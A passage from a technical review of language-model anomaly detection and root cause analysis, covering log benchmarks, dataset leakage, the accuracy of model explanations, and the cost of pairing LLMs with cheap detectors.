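The retrieved text slows detection. Mistral took 0.14 seconds per line on its own and 0.47 seconds with EnrichLog. A two-step version runs the short prompt first and retrieves past lines only if the model does not confidently call the new line normal. This cut the time to 0.23 seconds without hurting accuracy. Mistral reached an F1 of 0.99 on the full BGL test set of more than 900,000 lines, but at 0.23 seconds per line, one copy of the model would need more than two days to process them.

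Newer and larger models also need examples. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 600 five-line incidents from four public datasets. Half of the incidents were anomalous. With no examples, the model averaged an F1 of 0.57, well below the 0.67 that comes from flagging every incident. Adding the three most similar labelled incidents raised its F1 to 0.70 and the price from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 incidents. The short windows may have lowered the scores, because HDFS has labels for whole sessions and the five lines shown to the model might not include the fault.

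### Suspicious logins

Most of this research reuses old logs from clusters and supercomputers. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) instead generated login activity on a small test network, including simulated attacks. They condensed hundreds of events into 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous, and compared three language models with two existing security tools: Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for statistical changes.

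| Detector | Anomalies caught (of 51) | False alarms (of 24) | F1 | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.9 s |
| Always-alarm baseline | 51 | 24 | 0.81 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.8 s |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 | 0.48 | 4.9 s |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 | 0.47 | – |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 | 0.41 | – |

Qwen and the always-alarm baseline have the same F1, although Qwen raised one false alarm and the baseline 24.

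Llama's lead over the security tools was largest on 20 borderline anomalies, where it caught 16, Wazuh caught four and OpenSearch caught three. But the language models had an easier task. They received summaries such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP" instead of raw logs, along with seven signs of automated activity to look for. Someone had already selected and connected the relevant events, which is much of the work of detection. The results suggest that a language model can judge a well-prepared summary, but not that it could find the same attack in a day of raw logs.

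GPT-OSS failed for a different reason, as only 22 of its 75 replies had the required format. Of those 22, 21 were correct. Henshaw and Karmakar could not establish what caused the formatting failures. Their limit of 300 tokens per reply may have contributed, because GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### How repetitive the benchmarks are

The data make scores near 0.99 on HDFS and BGL look less impressive. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) found only 29 templates in HDFS, and its 575,061 sessions contain 589 different combinations of template counts. With a random split, 99.95% of test sessions have exactly the same counts as some training session, so a detector can do very well by memorizing the training sessions.

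Xiao and colleagues therefore tried harder splits. On HDFS, they put all sessions with the same counts into the same part of the data, so every pattern in the test set was new. On BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest, in windows of 100 lines. The table shows F1 scores. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many decision trees, and its word-vector version uses the words in each template.

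| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost on counts | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| LSTM on template order | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost on word vectors | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Every detector did worse, and the ranking changed. All four still beat the always-alarm baseline of 0.18 for the later BGL period, but they did much worse than the random split suggested. The new-patterns test is harsher than real use, because patterns recur in real systems and recognizing a familiar fault is valuable. The BGL result also depends on the period. In one earlier stretch of the log, XGBoost on counts had an average precision of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 in the main test.

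Nyyssölä and colleagues found that splitting the data randomly made a supervised detector look unrealistically good, but not the unsupervised detectors they tested. Unsupervised detectors train without labels, so they cannot memorize which patterns are faults.

Leakage can also come from the files themselves. BGL's raw lines include the label, so a language model given the raw text also gets the answer unless researchers remove the label, as Wang, Huang and colleagues did. The data may also have been in the models' training sets, since the supercomputer logs come from a 2007 study and HDFS from a 2009 one.

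### Easy anomalies and unstable proportions

Many of the anomalies are easy to detect. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021), Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues sorted the anomalies in Thunderbird, Spirit and BGL by type and found that the most common type was also the easiest to predict. A high average can therefore hide poor results on contextual anomalies. Earlier work cited by Nyyssölä and colleagues found that even a rule based on session length does well on HDFS.

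About two-thirds of the lines in Spirit are labelled as anomalies, and Nyyssölä and colleagues question whether events this common should count as anomalies. The share depends on how researchers group the lines. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022), 82% of Spirit's test groups are anomalous with one-hour windows, but only 3.5% are with 100-line windows. A detector that flags every group would therefore get an F1 score of 0.90 with the one-hour windows and 0.07 with the 100-line windows.

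Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models*, tested LogBERT on simulated company logs. It caught none of 8,000 attacks when attacks made up 80% of the test, but a third of attacks when the test contained nothing else. A detector that judges each session separately should catch about the same share of attacks whatever the mix. The result therefore suggests a problem with the threshold or the test sets, and is weak evidence about LogBERT itself.

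### When the software changes

Developers rewrite log messages when they update software. If an update changes "retrying block 7743" to "second read attempt for block 7743", the parser creates a template that is not in the detector's training data, although the meaning is the same.

In BGL, Xiao and colleagues' parser found 1,524 log templates by the end of the training period and another 1,222 later. More than half of the anomalous test windows contained at least one new template. Detectors based on counts or order treated every new template as the same "unknown" event. Word vectors helped with many, but 418 of the new templates contained no word from the training vocabulary. When the researchers also trained the word vectors on the later templates, without labels, average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

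A pretrained language model's main advantage here should be its large vocabulary. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained small BERT models on up to 100 labelled lines per template, about 53,000 lines in all, and tested them on the last 15% of BGL. The models caught 97.7% of the anomalies whose templates had not appeared during training. Henshaw and Karmakar summarize a study in which Hadadi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT models on logs from different versions of the same software. A fine-tuned GPT-3 was only slightly better than other supervised detectors, but its lead grew as the logs changed more.

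The fine-tuned models of Li, Wang and Lu also scored above 0.97 on later BGL logs, while Xiao and colleagues' detectors scored below 0.50. Pretraining may explain much of this gap, but the tests also differed. Xiao and colleagues judged windows of 100 lines, counting a whole window as anomalous if it contained even one alert, and the studies drew their test data differently. None of the studies ran both kinds of detector on the same split, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

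Peng and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval may mislead the model by returning irrelevant precedents when a log message is completely new. Precedents from another system can also mislead it, because the same message may be routine on one machine and serious on another.

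## Whether the explanations are true

After an alarm, an engineer still has to find out what went wrong. Developers often favor language models because they can write an explanation along with the alarm. But the explanation can be wrong even when the alarm is correct.

### Four claims in one alert

An explanation usually contains four claims: that something is wrong, where and when it happened, what kind of fault it is, and why it happened. Suppose a monitor sends this message about a storage cluster: "Disk 3 on server B began to fail at 03:05. Its read time rose from 12 to 900 milliseconds, which slowed the whole cluster. Replace the disk."

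In fact, a network card in server A began dropping packets at 02:41. Clients then sent more of their requests to server B, and its disks slowed under the extra load.

| Claim | In the message | In the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | The cluster is slow | The cluster is slow |
| Where and when | Server B, 03:05 | Server A, 02:41 |
| Kind of fault | Failing disk | Faulty network card |
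| Why | The disk slowed the cluster | Lost packets moved the load to server B |

A test of detection alone would count this message as a hit. The read times are also correct, so an engineer who checks them may replace a healthy disk while the network card keeps dropping packets.

An explanation can also be wrong about why the model raised an alarm. Suppose the model reacted to the word "error" in one log line, but its explanation cited slow reads. That explanation would be wrong even if the disk really were failing. An engineer who believed it would expect an alarm whenever reads slow down, and might not get one.

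These two kinds of false explanation need different tests. An explanation of what went wrong in the machine can be compared with a record of the fault. To test an explanation of why the model reached its verdict, researchers have to change the evidence it cites and see whether the verdict changes. On ARFBench, GPT-5 judged whether a graph contained an anomaly as accurately from the caption alone as with the plot, so a spike it mentions may not have affected its answer. The studies of storage and cloud failures described next test only whether the explanation matches what went wrong in the machine.

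### Known failures in a storage cluster

Stanzione and colleagues created the failures in SHAD, their October 2026 benchmark, so they know which component failed and when. Of the 215 series, 132 contain a failure and 83 are normal.

The first tests covered 18 detectors that do not use language models. Four neural networks trained on the normal series were among the best, along with KMeansAD, a clustering method that needs no such training. The differences between these five were not statistically significant. The trained networks were better at finding faint failures, such as the loss of one disk, while KMeansAD was better at finding failures that disturbed the whole cluster.

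A detector that scores each metric also gives a simple explanation, because the metrics with the highest scores contributed most to the alarm. Stanzione and colleagues checked whether these metrics belonged to the failed component. They used a ranking measure that equals 1 when all the right metrics come first. The table includes OmniAnomaly, a neural network that reconstructs its input.

| Failure | Metrics labelled, on average | Convolutional network | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
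|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Worsening network on one server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Storage processes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The detectors did about as well as a random order. Their attributions are parts of the anomaly score, so they accurately reflect the decision, but they do not identify the component that failed.

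How the researchers labelled the metrics explains part of this. Each server has exactly 47 metrics, so the labels seem to cover all of the failed component's metrics, whether or not they changed. They leave out effects on other components. When a disk disappears, for example, the cluster starts rebuilding the lost copies on other disks. A detector that highlights the rebuilding has found a real consequence of the failure but gets no credit for it.

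### What five language models made of the same failures

Stanzione and colleagues then tested Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral. The models received each series in one of three formats: 22 summary statistics per metric, a picture with a small plot of every metric, or a description of that picture written by the same model. They had to answer five questions in a single reply. The table shows the average over the five models for four of the questions.

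| Question | Measure | Statistics | Plots | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anomaly? | F1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| What type is it? | F1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Which metric does it affect? | Accuracy | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| When does it happen? | Accuracy | 7% | 7% | 2% |

The fifth question asked how severe the anomaly was, and no format averaged more than 0.16.

Four of the five models called nearly every series anomalous, and their scores on the first question are what a model would get by always answering "anomaly". Stanzione and colleagues do not state how they averaged F1 or how many series they used, but the published scores fit a test on 144 series, 12 of them normal. Always answering "anomaly" on those series gives an F1 of 0.957 for the anomalous class and 0 for the normal class. The average is 0.478, which is what Claude and Mistral both scored. If the test instead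 covered all 215 series and the average weighted each class by its size, always answering "anomaly" would give 0.47. In either case, the scores are not evidence that these models can tell a failure from normal operation.

The models scored 1 to 2% at naming a metric, which is lower than guessing would produce. The labels cover about 54 of the 171 metrics in an average failure, so a metric chosen at random would be right about 30% of the time. The models may have named symptoms that the labels leave out, such as slow requests across the whole cluster, or the grading may have been stricter than the question. The scores therefore do not directly measure how well the models understood the failures.

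The formats were also difficult. The summary statistics contained little information about when something happened, and with 171 plots in one picture, each was small. The models had only one call, so they could not examine any metric more closely.

### Adding a correct detector

Stanzione and colleagues told the models whether each series contained an anomaly, to test whether poor detection was causing the other errors. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points for naming a metric and 7.9 points for locating the time.

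Most of that gain may come from the normal series. If "none" counts as the right answer when nothing is wrong, a model that knows which 12 of the 144 series are normal gets 8.3% of the answers right without examining any failure. Grok's results without help fit this reading. It called most series normal and scored 4.8% both at naming a metric and at locating the time. The two scores would be the same if all its correct answers were "none".

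When the researchers also told the models which components the failure had affected, the gain in accuracy at locating the time of the failure rose to 14.5 points, bringing average accuracy to about 20%. F1 for the type of failure rose by only 0.05, although the affected components are a strong clue to it, and severity did not improve. Models that answer in a single step, at least, therefore got most of the explanation wrong even when detection was correct.

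The models were also prompted to give reasons for their answers. The study reports no score for those reasons, so its results cover the first three claims but not the fourth.

### Tracing a fault through cloud software

Root cause analysis identifies the component and fault that produced the symptoms in telemetry. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately from detection. Classical methods first turned metrics, logs and traces (records of calls between services) into alerts. Six open-weight models then received the alerts from a single fault. They could also use a map of the system's components and connections, either in the prompt or through tools.

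Each model gave three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault, the path by which the fault spread, and a justification for the choice. The researchers ran 48,000 trials on two systems, MicroSS (24 components and five types of fault) and Online Boutique (60 components and 15 types of fault).

The table shows how often the first hypothesis was right when the models alternated between reasoning and using tools. A path counts as possible if every step follows a real connection on the map, even if the fault took a different route.

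| System and model | Component right | Type right | Both right | Path possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS, Qwen3 32B | 35% | 41% | 29% | 11% |
| MicroSS, Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 42% | 27% | 62% |
| MicroSS, random guess | 10% | 20% | 2% | – |
| Online Boutique, Qwen3 32B | 10% | 10% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Online Boutique, Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 5% | 0.3% | 54% |
| Online Boutique, random guess | 2% | 7% | 0.1% | – |

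On Online Boutique, more than half of Llama 3.3's first hypotheses traced a possible path from the wrong component or the wrong type of fault. An engineer who checked only whether the connections exist would have accepted them. Qwen3 32B found the right fault more often but was much worse at describing a possible path, so a possible path is poor evidence that the diagnosis is right.

Removing metrics typically lowered accuracy on the component by 7 to 15 points. Removing logs lowered accuracy on the type of fault by up to 13 points, probably because the wording of a log message often indicates what went wrong. Removing traces often helped, raising the share of paths that were possible by up to 28 points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models given traces concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

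### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. They built a list of 16 failure types from 170 samples, then used GPT-5 to look for those failures in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning and tool use.

| Group | Failure types | How common |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Invented evidence; too little evidence; events in the wrong order; unsupported causes; fixing on one hypothesis too early; invalid inference; self-contradiction | The first four were the most common set on average |
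| Diagnosis | Misread metrics; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence; arbitrary choice of evidence | Similar across models |
| Procedure | Ignoring new evidence; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors | Varied most between models, though arithmetic errors were always rare |

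GPT-5 found an average of 4.6 failures per record when a model answered in one pass, 4.8 when it planned first, and 5.1 when it alternated between reasoning and tools. Giving the models tools therefore did not make their reasoning sounder, and it rarely made their diagnoses more accurate.

Four reasoning failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating work without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and ignoring new evidence. When any of these was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower and at least 45% lower in relative terms. This does not prove that the failures caused the errors, because a difficult case could produce both poor reasoning and a wrong answer.

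Models were correct more often when their reasoning showed either of two failures, relying on too little evidence or blaming the component that reports a symptom, than when it did not. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the test's design, which required three hypotheses even when a model had good evidence for only one. A weak second or third hypothesis counted as a reasoning failure even if the first was correct.

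The frequencies depend on GPT-5's judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring, but the review covered only 1% of the records GPT-5 judged. The six models are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so their failure rates may not apply to current systems.

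### Stopping at the first anomaly

The OpenRCA benchmark is closer to an engineer's work because the model has to find the evidence itself. Each case covers 30 minutes of telemetry, about 2 gigabytes. Depending on the question, the model must identify which component failed, why it failed, when the failure began (to within a minute), or some combination of these.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, July 2026) is an audit that examined OpenRCA's own agent, which writes and runs code to search the data. With GPT-5.2, the agent answered every part of the question correctly in eight of 70 cases from one deployment of an online shop and 13 of 78 from another. Gopal and Krishnan observed that it often left some files unexamined and tended to choose the first anomaly it found, but they do not report how often it did either.

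An anomaly found this way is usually real, so the explanation can be based on real readings and still be wrong about which component is at fault. The first anomaly may be a symptom, as in the invented alert, or it may come from an unrelated problem.

A separate experiment shows how harmful a preference for early anomalies can be. Gopal and Krishnan extracted the anomalies in advance and gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence with different instructions. Their standard procedure had five steps: list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, choose a cause (favouring the earliest anomaly) and review the choice.

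| Instructions to GPT-5.2 | Cases fully correct (of 78) |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 11 |
| Same procedure without the preference for the earliest anomaly | 19 |
| No procedure | 22 |
| Five-step procedure and rules from past failures | 28 |
| Rules from past failures, no procedure | 33 |

Removing the preference reduced the median error in the start time from 700 to 34 seconds. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the beginning of a 30-minute window often still contains effects of the previous fault, because the benchmark's faults occur close together. A model that applies the plausible rule that causes come before effects then picks the wrong incident. Each result comes from a single run, though, and the differences between versions with and without the procedure were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

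The gain from 11 to 28 cases was significant. The rules describe which signals distinguish one fault from another. GPT-5.2 had derived them from its own mistakes on the other deployment after seeing the correct answers. The model therefore seems to have lacked information about how faults appear in this particular system. Gopal and Krishnan also cite a study by Taeyoon Kim and colleagues (2026), who ran OpenRCA with five models and sorted the failures into 12 types. The most common types persisted in the more capable models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

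### Explaining an answer already given

Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the correct answer to each of the 70 cases from the first deployment and asked it to work back through the data to see whether the evidence had been available. The failed component showed anomalies in 69 cases, and in 65 it had an anomaly within a minute of the true start.

A careful reader might have solved fewer than 65 cases, because other components had anomalies too and the model had been told which ones to look for. Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that the data alone would not single out. Two reliability engineers agreed well with the model's classification of its errors on a sample of 30 judgements (kappa of 0.70 and 0.92), but they had also seen the answers.

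The explanations in the training data of VisAnomReasoner and ChatAD also lead to answers fixed in advance. A model trained on such text may learn to write a convincing justification without learning how to reach the answer from the data.

### Higher scores with numerical hints

The best evidence in favour of language-model explanations comes from a simpler task. Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, gave a model a single series and a marked interval, and asked questions about that interval. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and adds three hints to the prompt:

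- the readings in the interval, scaled and written as whole numbers
- features from a separate time-series model that has processed the whole series, so that the language model can judge the interval in context
- a fixed set of learned features that is the same for every series

Gemini 2.5 graded the answers, and the top score was 5. The table compares AXIS with other methods and with versions of AXIS that lack one hint. ChatTS is a language model trained to take time series as input.

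| Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | 4.19 | 3.02 | 3.65 |
| AXIS without the readings | 3.95 | 2.41 | 2.87 |
| AXIS without the features of the whole series | 4.09 | 2.75 | 2.44 |
| AXIS without the fixed features | 3.82 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| Prompt with the interval's readings | 3.78 | 2.84 | 3.32 |
| GPT-4o with a plot | 4.09 | 2.68 | 2.64 |
| ChatTS | 3.29 | 2.19 | 2.79 |

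AXIS scored highest on all three kinds of question. Removing the readings lowered its grade for accuracy on open-ended questions from 2.87 to 2.00. The drop supports the view that some poor explanations result from poor input and that developers can improve them without retraining the language model.

But scores for open-ended answers fell the most when AXIS lacked the fixed features, which contain no information about the series being explained. These features must help in some other way, such as by guiding the model towards the kind of answer that scores well on the benchmark. Lan and colleagues trained AXIS on explanations from their own benchmark, which probably gave it an advantage over methods such as GPT-4o. Even with all three hints, AXIS scored only 2.87 out of 5 for accuracy on open-ended questions.

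The task also leaves out much of what an engineer needs to know. AXIS receives the anomalous interval, so it does not have to find the anomaly. Most of the series are synthetic, and an anomaly added by a program has no underlying fault, such as a broken disk or network card, to identify. The results therefore concern explanations of why a pattern looks unusual in its series, while SHAD and OpenRCA cover failures in a real system.

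### Who grades an explanation

A language model wrote the reference explanations for AXIS. It was given both the anomalous interval and a normal version of it, and its prompts discouraged simply quoting readings. Another language model, Gemini 2.5, then graded the answers. Grading with a model makes it practical to score many explanations, but answers may score higher for resembling other model-written text.

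In one example that Lan and colleagues print, the grader, Gemini, gave an answer from AXIS the full 5.00 despite an error. AXIS correctly chose the option that the interval was stable, but it described a brief increase "at steps 6 and 7" and listed three values, 2.27, 1.73 and 2.38. A competing answer placed the last of these peaks at step 8. In a real incident, a wrong time like this could send an engineer to the wrong log entries.

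People also ranked the answers, and AXIS had the best average rank for each kind of question. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from a bias in Gemini's judgments. However, the explanation people rank highest can still be false. The volunteers who preferred VisAnomReasoner's explanations could see the true anomaly on the plot, so they could check the location an explanation gave but not the cause.

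Some benchmarks require explanations but do not grade them. In TriCalRAG, the test of log incidents, Patel and colleagues had models give a one-sentence root cause and a suggested remedy with each verdict. They scored only the verdicts, and acknowledge that they did not test the quality of the explanations. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral Small flagged every incident from one cloud system, although half were normal. It gave root causes for the normal incidents too, but these did not affect its F1 for detection, which was still about 0.67.

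## Combining language models with cheap detectors

A detector that does well on a benchmark can still fail as a live monitor, because anomalies are much rarer in live data and every check takes time and money.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 metrics every five minutes. That makes 288,000 windows a day. If 0.1% of them are anomalous, a detector with a recall of 90% catches 259 of the 288 anomalous windows. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal windows, it adds 2,877 false alarms a day, or one every 30 seconds. Its precision is

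259 / (259 + 2,877) = 8%

Perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The main way to improve a monitor like this is therefore to reduce false alarms.

Sending every window to a language model is also expensive. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured the cost and speed of calls that judge security alerts. A call to a small model, flash-lite, cost about $0.0008 and took 0.9 seconds, while a call to Gemini 4 cost $0.009 and took 6.1 seconds. If a window of readings costs the same as a security alert, 288,000 calls would cost $230 a day with the small model and about $2,600 a day with Gemini 4, or nearly $950,000 a year. To keep up, the company would need to run three calls at once with the small model and 21 with Gemini 4. Asking ten times per window, as SigLLM did, would multiply the total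 cost and the number of simultaneous calls by ten.

A language model costs less to use if it writes a detector that then runs without it, or if it checks only the windows that a cheap detector has flagged. It can also call statistical tools and weigh their results, which improves accuracy but does not by itself save money.

### Rules written in advance

*Argos* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a training job on 256 processors that hung because of a network fault. Every processor kept reporting full utilization while it waited, so the existing rules raised no alarm, and engineers stopped the job half an hour later. A one-line rule could detect this by raising an alarm if all processors stay at 100% for more than 15 minutes. But someone has to think of that rule, and each metric may need its own.

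Argos has a language model write the rules as Python code, using labelled data. The model then fixes any code that doesn't run and revises any rule that does worse on validation data than the previous version, with a separate prompt for each step. Without these repair and review steps, the rules had an average F1 of 0.13 on KPI, a set of internet-company metrics, while the best deep-learning detector scored 0.82. Adding the steps raised the rules' average F1 3.8-fold. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer ones probably write better first drafts.

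Argos also keeps the company's existing detector and learns two sets of rules from the detector's mistakes. One set adds alarms that the detector missed, and the other cancels false ones. The combination beat the best other method's F1 by 9.5% on KPI and by up to 28.3% on Microsoft's own data. On one KPI metric, the rules alone scored 0.67, while the existing detector and the combination both scored 0.99. Gu and colleagues call this an accuracy guarantee, but the checks cover only validation data, so the combination could still do worse than the original detector on new data.

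At Amazon, Zhang and Jain (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, used language models to produce the labels as well. The task was to decide whether the latest weekly stock figure for a product was anomalous. The method has three stages:

1. Several vision-language models judge plots of the data, with instructions about what matters to the business. The program keeps a label only if all the models agree, and people review samples and correct the instructions.
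2. A language model turns the models' written reasons and some summary statistics into rules. It then revises them repeatedly, for example by lowering a threshold when the rules miss too many anomalies.
3. A language model sorts the finished rules into named categories, such as "Moderate Stock Pressure", without changing what they detect.

One of the resulting rules flags a product if its recent average is below 3 and its current value is at least 12. The table gives results for 10,000 products, 892 of them anomalous. Flagging every product would score 0.16.

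| Detector | F1 | Time for 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 0.96 | 5.1 hours |
| Amazon Nova Pro, asked directly | 0.94 | 1.5 hours |
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 4 seconds |
| Amazon's existing isolation forest | 0.82 | 21 minutes |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.80 | 7 minutes |

The difference in speed is decisive for a company with hundreds of millions of products. At these rates, the rules would take 12 hours to check 100 million products, and Claude would take almost six years.

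Vision-language models also labelled the test data, though people reviewed the labels. Claude's accuracy of 0.96 and the rules' 0.92 therefore mostly measure how well they reproduce that labelling. The isolation forest and Anomaly Transformer did not learn from these labels, so XGBoost and a random forest trained on them are a fairer comparison. In a test of only five weeks, both got worse during a holiday week, when demand rose for many products at once, while the rules held up.

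### Programs that replace the model

The program for tables that Nguyen and colleagues tested goes further than a list of thresholds. Gemini 3.0 receives a summary of the normal rows and writes a program that gives each new row a score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts:

- how unusual each value is for its column
- whether a column is abnormal although the columns that influence it are normal
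- how far the row lies from typical rows, allowing for how the columns vary together

The last part can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values.

The program scored 0.741 on the 12 tables with categories, against 0.697 for AnoLLM, but two-thirds of that lead comes from one table with 56 anomalies. On 12 purely numerical tables, the program scored about 0.91, and several older methods scored nearly as high.

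Much of the performance comes from simple statistics. When the prompt described only the individual columns, the resulting program scored 0.711. Adding the influences between columns raised this to 0.725, and adding typical rows raised it to 0.741. The choice of language model mattered about as much, since programs by DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.707. But the prompt specifies the three parts of the score, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test a fixed hand-written program with the same parts. It is therefore unclear how much it helps to have a model write a new program for each table.

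*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026) gave the model more freedom. Claude Opus 4.8 started from a simple program and edited it about 100 times in an hour. After each edit, a fixed test measured how well the program found artificial anomalies inserted into training data, so the search needed no real labels. The final detector for single series describes each window with 19 numbers, mostly about how the window's energy is spread across frequencies, and measures how far that description is from those of normal windows.

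This detector and a similar one for several signals run without a graphics processor or a language model. In a test on 16 groups of TSB-AD series, they ranked first most often on all four measures, ahead of deep-learning detectors and the foundation model TimeRCD. However, the comparison left out KMeans, which did best on the precision-based measures for single series in TAB, the other large benchmark.

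The language model contributed to the result, because other models wrote different and mostly weaker programs under the same conditions, though GPT-5.6 Terra's program was slightly better than Claude's on multivariate TSB-AD data. Each model had only one session per type of data, so luck may explain some of the differences.

Written detectors can go out of date when the system they watch changes. A stock threshold of 12 may be sensible this year but useless after the company changes how it orders goods. Refitting the detector on recent data helps, but *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a detector that keeps updating may learn to treat anomalies as normal. The paper describes CALM, a system in which a language model separates brief disturbances from lasting changes and retrains the detector only on the lasting ones. CALM would not protect against a lasting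 fault, such as the wind turbine that stayed in an abnormal state for weeks.

### Asking which detector to use

A company could also ask a language model to pick an existing detector. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. For each of five datasets, each model received a description of the dataset and summaries of the available detectors, and made five recommendations.

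The recommended detectors usually beat the average one and sometimes came close to the best. But the models recommended the same few detectors repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1 chose one of the same two in 22 of 25 cases, and the detector that OpenAI's o3-mini chose most often generally performed poorly. The reasons given were generic, such as "effective for high-dimensional data", and often had no clear connection to the dataset. The advice is therefore better than choosing at random but too unreliable to follow without testing it.

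All five datasets contained text, such as news articles and spam messages, so the results may not apply to sensor readings. For numerical data, a company could test the candidates on artificial anomalies, as Berghaus did, instead of relying on a recommendation.

### Letting the model use statistical tools

Other systems keep the language model in the loop but leave the calculations to ordinary software. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, built one called SAGE, which works in four steps:

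1. Statistical tools analyse a window of 400 readings. They include tests for outliers, sudden changes of level and changes in frequency.
2. Four "analyzers" interpret the results and plots. Each is the same language model with different instructions, and looks for odd points, structural changes, changes of rhythm or changes of shape.
3. Another call to the model weighs their findings. It also receives similar normal stretches, with copies that contain artificial anomalies. It scores each suspected anomaly from 0 to 100 and drops those below 50.
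4. A final call writes a report for the engineer.

The table gives F1 without point adjustment on Yahoo, KPI and WSD, a set of web-service metrics. The language model is Claude Sonnet 4.6 unless stated otherwise. The "remainder" detector removes the trend and seasonal pattern and flags large values in what is left, without using a language model.

| Detector | Yahoo | KPI | WSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
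| SAGE | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| SAGE without plots | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Remainder | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SAGE without separate analyzers | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SAGE with GPT-5.1 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| LLMAD | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| SAGE without tools | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

SAGE does better on average than the remainder detector, a single simple tool, but without its own tools it does worse. The combination therefore seems to help, but only with a strong enough model, since SAGE with GPT-5.1 also scores below the remainder detector. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the same tool results to a program without a language model. Such a program might match SAGE, although averaging the scores of three classical detectors gave only 0.43.

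SAGE was better at finding some anomalies than at naming them. In a test with artificial anomalies, its analyzer for changes of shape located 97% of them, but the system named the type correctly in only 31% of the cases it detected. Its list of nine types is also fixed, so it cannot correctly name a new kind of fault.

The main obstacle to using SAGE live is the time and number of tokens it needs. One window takes about 80 seconds and typically 27,000 tokens. Rerunning SAGE on 1,000 metrics after every five-minute reading would require about 267 copies running at once and nearly 8 billion tokens a day. Using windows that don't overlap would reduce the work to 720 windows a day, which one copy could process in 16 hours. But each window would take 33 hours to fill, so an alarm could come more than a day late.

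### Sorting the alarms of a cheap detector

Kang and colleagues suggest that a detector that needs little compute could choose the windows for SAGE to examine, though they have not tested this. The same approach has worked without language models. In *CARE*, Chao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize windows that are almost certainly normal and sent only the others to a slower detector. This made detection 2.7 to 4.8 times as fast as the most accurate existing methods, with competitive accuracy.

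*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports the daily flow through such a system for security events:

| Stage | Items a day |
|---|---|
| Events | 422,509 |
| Signals from cheap detectors | 4,732 |
| Combined alerts sent to the language model | 85 |
| Alerts the model kept | 22 to 26 |

Another 21 rare and severe signals went straight to the analysts, who saw 42 to 47 alerts a day in total, two or three of them false. The language model cost $0.07 or $0.76 a day, depending on which one the system used. It removed about 70% of the alerts it received, but the earlier steps had already reduced 422,509 events to about a hundred alerts.

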